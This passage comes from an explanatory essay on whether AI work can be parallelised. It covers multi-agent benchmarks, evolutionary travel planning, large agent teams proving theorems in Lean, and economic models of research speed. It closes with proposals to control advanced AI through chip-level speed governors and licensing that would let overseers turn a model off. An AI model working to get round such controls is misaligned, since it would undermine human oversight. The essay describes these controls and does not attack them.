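| 2 | 010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
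| 6 | 110 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

For an even number of disks, pegs 1 and 2 must be swapped in the result. For example, the millionth move of the 20-disk puzzle can be found without knowing the 999,999 moves before it. Here d = 64, so the move involves disk 7. The formula gives pegs 0 and 2, so after the swap the disk moves from peg 0 to peg 1.

The usual recursive solution provides a less specialised shortcut. To move 20 disks from peg 0 to peg 2, a player moves the top 19 to peg 1, moves the largest disk to peg 2, and moves the 19 on top of it. The second half starts from a known position, so a worker can write down the middle move and give the two halves to two other workers, who split them in the same way. After 20 rounds, the workers have written down every move.

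All three methods can use one call per move, not counting the extra votes:

| Method | Calls | Calls in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Next move from the current position | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| Recursive splitting | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Direct formula | 1,048,575 | 1 |

Because the puzzle is predictable, Meyerson and colleagues knew in advance the correct position before every move. They could therefore test many moves at the same time when they estimated error rates. Voting would work just as well if all the moves ran in parallel, although someone moving real disks would still have to make them in order.

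A long plan can therefore have very little serial depth, but only a system that knows or discovers the shortcut can benefit. MAKER's prompt contained neither the formula nor the recursive method. For repeated squaring, the only known shortcut of this kind requires the factors of n.

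## Which trips and crafting tasks can be planned in parallel

MAKER's prompt gave the model a strategy for choosing every move in the Tower of Hanoi. In most planning tasks, the model has to work out the steps itself, and several workers working in parallel might do that faster than one. Studies of teams of AI agents report large gains on some tasks and large losses on others.

### Single agents and teams

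An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

- A single agent does everything in one loop and sees its whole history.
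- Three independent agents work on the task without any contact. A final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and reads their reports, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds, and each reads what the others write.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also send each other some messages.

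Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. The table gives average success rates, with each team's change relative to the single agent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
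| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Plancraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The financial questions would typically take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. A single agent searched one source at a time, starting with the news and then company filings, and didn't cover enough. In a centralized team, one worker took news and regulation, another took filings, and a third looked at the company's operations. Kim and colleagues credit the team's gain to this division of labour. But independent agents, which had no orchestrator and didn't communicate, achieved about 70% of that gain, so much of it seems to come from searching more widely.

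Some of the gain on financial questions may also come from extra compute. Kim and colleagues meant to give every arrangement the same budget, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task for each. A single agent took about 7 turns and a centralized team about 28, so an equal budget would leave about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. But other figures in the paper suggest that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents, because single agents had about three times as much success per token and the average success rates were almost the same. Extra tokens would not explain the losses on Plancraft.

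### Crafting a green bed

Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024), in *Plancraft*, built the crafting benchmark from Minecraft's inventory screen. The screen has 36 storage slots, a 3 × 3 crafting grid and one output slot. The player can move items or smelt them in a furnace. When the items in the grid match one of 634 recipes, the product appears in the output slot, and taking it out uses up the ingredients. The player has at most 30 steps to make a given item. In one task, the player has a cactus and a white bed and has to make a green bed:

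| Step | Action | Items afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Cactus and white bed in storage |
| 1 | Smelt the cactus | Green dye and white bed in storage |
| 2 | Move the dye into the grid | Dye in the grid, white bed in storage |
| 3 | Move the white bed into the grid | Dye and white bed in the grid, green bed in the output slot |
| 4 | Take the green bed | Green bed in storage, grid empty |

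The player has to smelt the cactus before moving the dye, and has to put both ingredients in the grid before taking the green bed. Only the white bed can be moved at any time before the last step. Even if the player could do two things at once, the task would take three steps instead of four.

More complicated items leave more planning to divide between workers. To make a bed from scratch, the player needs planks and wool, so one worker could plan how to get the planks while another plans how to get the wool. But they would have to take turns using the single crafting grid, and if both planned to use the same ingredient, one of them would find it gone.

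All four kinds of team did much worse than a single agent on Plancraft. The decentralized team solved 33.2% of the tasks and the centralized team 28.2%. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite into the grid and taking the wall. A centralized team assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because a lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Kim and colleagues argue that messages used up tokens the agents needed to keep track of the game. The team settings may have made this worse, since a worker had at most three steps per round and even a green bed takes four actions.

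This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in other ways too. The study's most reliable statistical finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with an estimated break-even point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Plancraft is above that level and financial analysis is below it, so the success rate would predict both results without reference to sequential steps. But it doesn't explain the size of the loss on Plancraft, because single agents did even better on the office tasks, where most teams had little effect.

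Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score. Plancraft and financial analysis scored almost the same (0.419 and 0.407). Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that sequential dependence matters more than complexity. But the score partly reflects how badly teams did on each benchmark, so it is weak evidence for what causes teams to fail.

### Newer tests of agent teams

*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi describe the earlier study's budget matching as looser than their own. They enforced a generous limit on every conversation, allowing the team to write four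 times as much as a single agent wrote in a fairly long one.

The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points. In two combinations of model and company, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that the team would do better, but it did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

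Much of this loss may come from a flaw in the team's design. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered the database agent to use tools that didn't exist. When ordered to change a record, the database agent followed the order exactly only 25% of the time. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. So the result is better evidence about the harm of dividing information badly than about teams in general.

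Teams of newer models can also take longer and use more tokens than single agents. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares single agents and teams built from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in 48 matched pairs of runs. The teams wrote 23 times as many tokens in total, and typically took 1.8 times as long with Sol and 4 times as long with Opus.

### Evolving a travel plan

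Parallel planning has worked much better on trips and meetings. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested three ways of using up to 800 drafts per problem. A program checked every complete plan against the requirements.

In best-of-n, the model wrote independent plans until the checker accepted one. In sequential revision, it started with ten plans and revised each up to 80 times, using the checker's comments. The third method, Mind Evolution, kept four populations of plans. In each generation, the model combined and rewrote plans, first as a critic discussing their faults and then as an author correcting them. Plans with higher scores were more likely to become parents. Good plans were regularly copied from one population to the next, and the weakest populations were replaced.

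Most of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. The costs are averages per problem at October 2024 prices:

| Method | Travel with budget and preferences | Multi-city trips | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6%, $0.001 | 20.6%, under $0.001 | 20.8%, $0.001 |
| Best-of-n | 55.6%, $0.47 | 77.2%, $0.10 | 69.4%, $0.39 |
| Sequential revision | 82.8%, $2.75 | 74.4%, $3.23 | 62.0%, $2.53 |
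| Mind Evolution | 95.6%, $0.29 | 96.2%, $0.17 | 85.0%, $0.52 |

Sequential revision was expensive because the model had to read 35.5 million tokens per travel problem, compared with 3.1 million for Mind Evolution. It wrote less than 0.3 million. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 11.7% of the travel problems with a single attempt at each, at $0.60 per problem. It had no feedback from the checker, so this result doesn't show how well a long chain of thought would do with that feedback.

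Best-of-n did badly on the travel problems partly because the prompts left out some of the rules, such as returning to the starting city or not visiting a restaurant twice. The other two methods could learn these rules from the checker's comments, but each best-of-n attempt started without them. On the multi-city trips, best-of-n did slightly better than sequential revision.

Mind Evolution still has to write some drafts one after another. Each population goes through up to ten generations of four drafts each, so a plan can take 40 drafts in a row. In the published version, each population also waits for plans from the one before it, which raises the maximum to 160. Most searches were much shorter. The average travel problem took 174 calls, or a little over two generations, which would be about 12 drafts in a row if the populations ran at the same time.

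Lee and colleagues also varied the balance between depth (generations) and width (conversations per population) on trips to ten cities. Ten generations with five conversations solved 87.5% of the problems. Five generations with ten conversations produced the same number of plans but solved 82.5%. Thirteen generations with four conversations solved 85.0%.

### The theorem on sequential decisions

The experiments can't rule out a better way of organising the workers. Liu and colleagues prove that if NC and P differ, some decision problems have no efficient parallel method. Under this assumption, for any method that chooses actions in polylogarithmic depth with polynomially many processors, and any fraction, however small, there is a problem on which the method earns less than that fraction of the best possible reward.

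The proof uses circuits that alternate between AND gates, which output 1 if all their inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is 1. A gate's depth is the length of the longest path to it from the circuit's inputs. Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 is P-complete, even if the answer only has to be right to within a constant factor.

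Liu and colleagues turn the question into a choice between such a circuit, shown with its inputs, and a simple chain of k gates that all output 1. The agent's first pick commits it to one of the two, and it can then pick more gates only from that one. Its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it picked, or zero if any gate it picked outputs 0. A good agent will therefore choose the circuit only if the circuit has a gate that outputs 1 at a depth comparable to k or greater.

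Suppose an agent always earns at least half of the best possible reward. We can then estimate the depth of a circuit's deepest gate that outputs 1 by having the agent compare the circuit with chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at the same time. If the agent prefers the circuit to a chain of 256 but prefers a chain of 512 to the circuit, the depth must lie between 128 and 1,024. If the depth were less than 128, the first choice would earn less than half the best reward. If it were more than 1,024, the second choice would. The agent's choices therefore give the depth to within a constant factor. An agent that could make them in few serial steps would provide a fast parallel method for a P-complete problem.

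The agent sees the whole circuit from the start, and nothing in the environment is random, so it only has to work out what follows from the circuit. But the environment is artificial, and the theorem concerns only the worst case. The theorem also allows a long serial training process to find a good policy that then runs quickly, much as training replaced some of the search in Hex. Liu and colleagues conclude that parallel computation can't substitute for serial computation in reinforcement learning, a broader claim than they prove.

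They suspect that many other decision problems behave the same way and point out that linear programming is also P-complete to approximate. Companies use linear programming to plan production and deliveries by finding the quantities that give the best result within a set of limits.

Crafting has the same structure as the circuits. An item is like an OR gate, because a player can get it if at least one of its recipes works, and a recipe is like an AND gate, because it needs all its ingredients. In a game with unlimited ingredients and arbitrarily long chains of recipes, working out what a player can make would be P-complete. Plancraft is far from this case, because Dagan and colleagues left out any task for which their search program's plan was longer than 30 steps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the agent teams failed there.

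### Features that make a plan resist parallel work

Workers can divide a plan into parts, extend several partial plans and keep the best, or make several complete attempts. Each approach has requirements that a task may not meet.

Dividing a plan works badly when constraints tie all its parts together. One trip problem requires 16 days in five cities, with five days in Madrid, six in Santorini and three each in Frankfurt, Zurich and Riga. The traveller wants to see a show in Madrid from day 3 to day 7 and attend a wedding in Santorini between days 7 and 12. Best-of-n gave Madrid seven days, which left only one for Riga. A worker that planned only the Madrid stay could not have detected the shortage in Riga.

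Workers can still plan in parallel under such constraints if each proposes a complete plan and a program can check it. Once the lengths of the stays are known, the order of the cities fixes all the dates. Five cities have 120 possible orders and ten have about 3.6 million, and a computer could check them all in parallel. Constraints mainly make each attempt less likely to be right. Single attempts and best-of-n succeeded less often on longer travel problems, while the trend for Mind Evolution was less clear.

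A search that extends partial plans needs a way to score them. Plancraft has a natural score, the number of steps still needed, but the benchmark doesn't show it to the agent. In the circuit environment, the only reward comes at the end, and a single wrong gate reduces it to zero. Web tasks seem to have a similar problem. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports that one plan with one candidate action solved 83.3% of the tasks in one benchmark, while two plans with four candidate actions each solved 80.6% using eight times the budget.

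Lee and colleagues wrote complete itineraries and scored their faults, which avoided having to score half-finished ones. The success rate on travel problems was 91.1% when the checker's feedback described the faults and 76.1% when it gave only a score. Financial analysis gained from parallel work without any such score, because an orchestrator can combine three reports instead of choosing between them.

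The most obvious obstacle to dividing a plan is that some steps need the state left by the previous step. This fits the contrast between Plancraft and financial analysis, where one worker can read a company's filings without knowing what another found in the news. Trips are an exception. The day a traveller reaches the fourth city depends on the three earlier stays, but calculating it takes a few additions, and a model can write the whole itinerary in one draft. The dependence matters more when each step takes a lot of reasoning, or when the planner has to act before it can see the result.

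In the second case, much depends on whether the planner can simulate or reset the world. Plancraft is deterministic and shows the player everything, so a system could give each of three agents its own copy of the game and keep any attempt that produced the right item. With the same number of steps per agent, this would solve at least as many tasks as one agent does. If the attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, a success rate of 56.8% per attempt would rise to 92% over three attempts. The independent agents' 17.0% is therefore due more to how the study combined their work than to the nature of crafting.

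In customer service, a company can't restart a conversation with a real customer, as Yang and Shi could with their simulated ones, and a wrongly cancelled booking may be impossible to restore. Extra agents could prepare for several likely replies, as a chess program does, but they would still have to wait for the customer's answer before taking the next step.

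## Thousands of agents on one mathematical problem

Most teams in those planning studies had three or four agents. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported mathematical results from teams of a few dozen to ten thousand agents. Formal mathematics suits large teams because software can check each contribution before other agents rely on it.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each problem, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B the flow stays smooth, while in C and D it can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed to act on the fluid.

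OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a team of agents had proved statements C and D of the problem. Their solution is a vortex that shrinks and stretches as it spirals inward, so that its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. The proof is also written in Lean, so a compiler has checked every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as resolved. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Because the proof uses an outside force, it doesn't settle whether the flow of a viscous fluid can break down without one.

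The project began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The researchers set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. Agents within a group could message each other. Different groups received different versions of the problem, so some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown.

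One of the easier problems on the list concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a smooth flow can break down there even without an outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, collect the most useful ideas from each group, which they then used to prompt the other groups. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compares this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups" in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours.

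According to OpenAI, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, each would have written 13 million tokens, or about 41 per second, and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. One agent writing at that speed would need a century to produce as much text, but the longest chain of dependent reasoning in the run can't have lasted more than 88 hours. An unknown share of the text also went into dead ends and repeated work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

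The controversy concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved the version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and their work turned out to be the source of the rumour. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster published a complaint about OpenAI along with a hastily released version of the pair's results. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that problem first, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The rumour itself may also have helped, since it suggested that problems of this kind could be solved.

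### How a proof splits into lemmas

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents had written a complete proof in Lean, following a simplified form of Wiles's proof. The project therefore shows how well a team can divide work when it already knows the outline.

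Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes the argument. Suppose that some a, b and c did satisfy the equation for a prime exponent p. They would define a particular curve, called the Frey curve, and three large results about it lead to a contradiction:

- Work by Barry Mazur shows that a certain algebraic object attached to the curve, its mod p representation, can't be broken into simpler ones.
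- Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
- Kenneth Ribet's theorem then implies that there is a modular form of a type called weight 2 and level 2, but none exists.

Each of these results depends on smaller ones, called lemmas, which agents can keep splitting until each piece is small enough for one agent to prove. The pieces form a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows point from each statement to the statements its proof uses, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start.

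The agents can prove the statements out of the order of the arrows. Lean lets an author leave a proof blank and use the statement elsewhere, so one agent can work out what follows from a lemma while another is still proving it. The agents put Fermat's theorem at the top of the graph on the first day. By the second day they had proved a step called the 3–5 switch, but on the fifth they were still working on the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which comes earlier in Wiles's argument. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi saves serial steps in a similar way.

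A false lemma can waste all the work that relies on it, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. Planning how to split the problem and finding the right statements remain partly serial, because an agent may discover only in the middle of a proof that it needs a different lemma.

### From dozens of agents to a thousand

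The first attempts at Fermat's theorem failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), which describes the platform Anthropic then adopted. Prove2Me, developed at Columbia University, stores the graph of statements outside the agents' contexts. Agents can query it for unproved pieces that are ready to work on, and search plain-language descriptions for lemmas to reuse. It keeps each statement and its proof in separate files, which speeds up checking and prevents agents from editing the same file.

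The run on the platform lasted from 7 to 17 August and used about 6 billion output tokens. Tianyi Peng of Anthropic, who helped design the platform, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day, more than 10,000 by the sixth and about 29,500 by the end. Their forecasts were too cautious. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

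*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. A lead agent split up the problem and assigned the pieces to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a program checked them. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens and producing a proof a seventh as long.

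This team had considerable help from the first one. Its instructions listed 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones, and supplied the definitions as well as 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had proved. The team also used a newer model. The difference between the two runs therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents.

The new run took about a ninth of the time because the team wrote about a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast. It needed fewer tokens probably largely because of the better model and the supplied material. The team wrote about 19,000 tokens per second, compared with 6,300 in August, but the number of agents had grown by much more than a factor of three. Each agent in the larger team averaged about 19 tokens per second, compared with at least 63 in the first team if it had no more than 100 agents.

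Many of the 1,000 agents must therefore have spent much of their time not writing. Agents have to wait for Lean to check their files and for the lead to assign tasks, and there may be too few tasks for all of them. With 60 statements and 999 helpers, the lead would have had to split each statement into about 17 pieces on average to keep everyone busy.

When smaller teams of agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the larger run, Martin and colleagues gave every agent its own virtual machine.

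The division of labour also suited the models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with defined requests and responses, but struggle as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. A Lean statement is an unusually precise request, and the compiler can check whether the response fulfils it. Research without such statements would need more of the open-ended cooperation that current agents find difficult.

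### One agent and one prompt

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute on average.

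*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. The company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and produced a result for roughly one in eleven. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for objects that disprove conjectures.

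Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of this compute is equivalent to 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least 6,500 times as many tokens. If the failed attempts used as many tokens as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together used 4 to 80 billion, still fewer than the Navier–Stokes proof alone. Agents working on separate problems also don't need to coordinate. A company that wants as many theorems as possible may therefore do better with thousands of separate attempts than with one large team, though a particular theorem might still require a team.

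However, these results don't show that one chain of thought is enough. OpenAI described an earlier model in this product line, GPT-5 Pro, as using parallel computation while it answers, so "one agent" may mean several chains. The upper end of the token estimate also suggests this, since 20 million tokens in three hours is about 1,900 per second. The three hours measure compute, so the agent may have taken more or less time than that.

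Some of the results also depend on others in the release, so a chain of reasoning can extend across several papers even if each agent worked alone. One paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900, and the proof uses two other new results, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity. Four other papers cite a result that excludes the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from a quarter of the strip where they could lie. That result did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute.

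### Missing comparisons

The large runs differ in so many ways that their speeds say little about the value of extra agents:

| Run | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Help at the start or along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not reported | Several versions of the problem |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion | The Euler solution, ideas from other groups |
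| Fermat, August | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion | A published proof, occasional priorities from a researcher |
| Fermat, second run | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion | 59 milestones, 47 proved lemmas |
| Typical October result | Usually one | Not reported | 1 to 20 million (estimate) | A single prompt |

None of the reports compares a team with one long-running agent on the same problem at equal compute. For Navier–Stokes, that comparison would take a century at the speed estimated above. A more practical experiment would give the same 88 hours to a single agent, a team of 10,000 agents that can't communicate, and a team of 10,000 that can. Comparing the single agent with the first team would show how much more attempts help, and comparing the two teams would show how much communication helps.

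The companies also publish mostly successes. OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems in the September project, including about 170 billion on problems other than Navier–Stokes. The announcement reports a solution to only one of those other problems, the Euler problem. But the team did solve a problem open for about 90 years, which small experiments on easier tasks might not have predicted.

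Controlled experiments from 2026 generally find that returns from adding agents fall quickly, but they involve far fewer agents. In the PaCoRe experiments, voting stopped improving after 16 chains. In the programming study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 16 threads of repair did only modestly better than one. Communication can change when returns fall, as it did when PaCoRe's chains received one another's conclusions.

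*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that adding agents mainly increases speed. On harder problems, the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly" and may stop altogether. Naam compares the measured gains at up to 100 agents with the assumptions in models of AI self-improvement, then extends both to a billion agents. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, and Naam acknowledges wanting more experimental data.

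Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. These figures do not come from a controlled experiment. The supply of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and agents may have used the extra tokens to design better ones. Still, the figures suggest that token use is a poor measure of research output.

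### Trammell's ceiling on useful effort

Economists typically model the rate of research progress as proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. If the power is one half, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 1,000 times as fast. Returns diminish, but in this model enough researchers can still achieve any rate of progress.

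Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many join the project, they can't do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

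Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the model, called parallelization technology. It covers whatever lets people or agents divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. A simulator that tests many factory layouts at once is one example, and software for coordinating agents is another. Effective research effort is then

the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelization technology can put to use).

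Suppose a laboratory has 100 agents and its tools can support useful work by 1,000. Adding agents speeds up research only until there are 1,000. If the number of agents grows tenfold each year and the capacity of the tools grows threefold, the laboratory will have 10,000 agents after two years but useful work for only 9,000. From then on, effective effort will triple each year. Amdahl's law sets a similar ceiling for a fixed job, but here better tools can raise the ceiling.

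This affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research produce better systems, which then do still more research. In the conventional model, the outcome depends on whether additional research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, progress keeps accelerating. Trammell distinguishes three cases once the ceiling is included:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs. The ceiling doesn't matter, and the conventional forecast holds.
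- It improves faster than the general level of technology but more slowly than research inputs. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Two features of AI research could keep the ceiling low. First, experiments have serial depth, since some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only a technological advance such as faster chips shortens each run. Second, researchers need plans that don't overlap, and they have to learn from one another's results. They can't run every possible experiment at once, because even a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, which is the same problem as the impossibly large lookup table from complexity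 theory.

The Fermat runs give some idea of how fast the ceiling can rise. Agents that had lost track of the project without a dependency graph could finish it with one, and a few months later a much larger team managed with a general-purpose database. Parallelization technology improved quickly, although part of the progress came from better models. But the task had a known outline and a perfect checker, and no one, including Anthropic, has shown how quickly the ceiling rises for research that lacks them.

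Trammell proposes to measure the limits of parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period. He suggests making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, cheaper to train. Researchers would record how much progress each group makes, at what size additional agents mostly repeat work or make coordination harder, and how much that size changes with better tools. Fixing the period helps separate these limits from the tendency of a field's remaining ideas to get harder to find as it advances. But NanoGPT takes little time to train, so agents could run many rounds of experiments. The same number of agents might be much less useful on research where each experiment takes weeks.

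Even if the ceiling is low, automation could speed up research in other ways. Each instance could become more capable, for example by developing better judgement about which experiments to run. Developers could also make instances more varied. Trammell regards the lack of variety as a serious weakness of current models, because copies share the same biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. The experiments by Rance and colleagues support the case for variety on a small scale, since mixing models helped revision get past repeated wrong answers.

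### Soares on research that doesn't add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. His 2022 post *A note about differential technological development* distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs a long series of steps. Soares argued that if alignment needs a lot of serial research, work that brings advanced AI closer leaves less time for it, and adding researchers can't make up for the lost time.

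Nate Soares's 2023 post *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* suggests that a team of alignment researchers four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that talented newcomers to alignment usually start their own research direction instead of speeding up someone else's. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had separate research programmes, and neither sped up the other's.

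This observation doesn't rule out a benefit from more researchers. Ten people pursuing ten directions are more likely than one person to include the right idea, just as best-of-n sampling raises coverage without shortening any chain. But the field still needs a way to recognise the right idea, and pursuing other directions in parallel doesn't reduce the time that idea takes to develop.

OpenAI's superalignment plan, announced in July 2023, relied on a more optimistic view. The company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of compute to scale up its work. Copies of a model may combine their work better than people do. Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same weights and context and share code and experiment logs without years of training. An AI system could assign a thousand copies to one research programme,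 whereas a thousand independent-minded scientists would probably start several hundred. But the copies may all overlook the same things.

Another reply is that serial research doesn't have to take as long as it has taken people. An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a human can do ten years of serial thinking in one year, if it doesn't have to wait for experiments. A system may also find a shorter route. The October results include problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and a typical result used as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The time a field has spent on a question is therefore weak evidence about how long the shortest chain of reasoning to an answer is.

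Soares's claim is harder to test because it concerns alignment, where researchers still disagree about which questions to ask and what would count as an answer. Those mathematicians had already stated their problems precisely, and the model could draw on decades of earlier papers. In alignment, someone would have to work out which statements to prove before a lead agent could hand out 60 of them.

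## Proposals to cap thinking speed but not the number of copies

A few proposals for keeping advanced AI under control would limit how fast or how long a system thinks, so that people could follow its work and step in. They rely on the idea that if some work needs a long series of steps, slowing down every AI system would delay it, however many copies were running. The proposals differ in what they would measure, and some would also restrict the number of copies.

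### A speed limit in the chips

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Aguirre lists controls that manufacturers could build into AI chips. One would stop a model from running faster than a limit set by a "governor", by default the chip's seller. Others would let a chip connect only to approved chips, or license a small amount of computation at a time, so that the governor could turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

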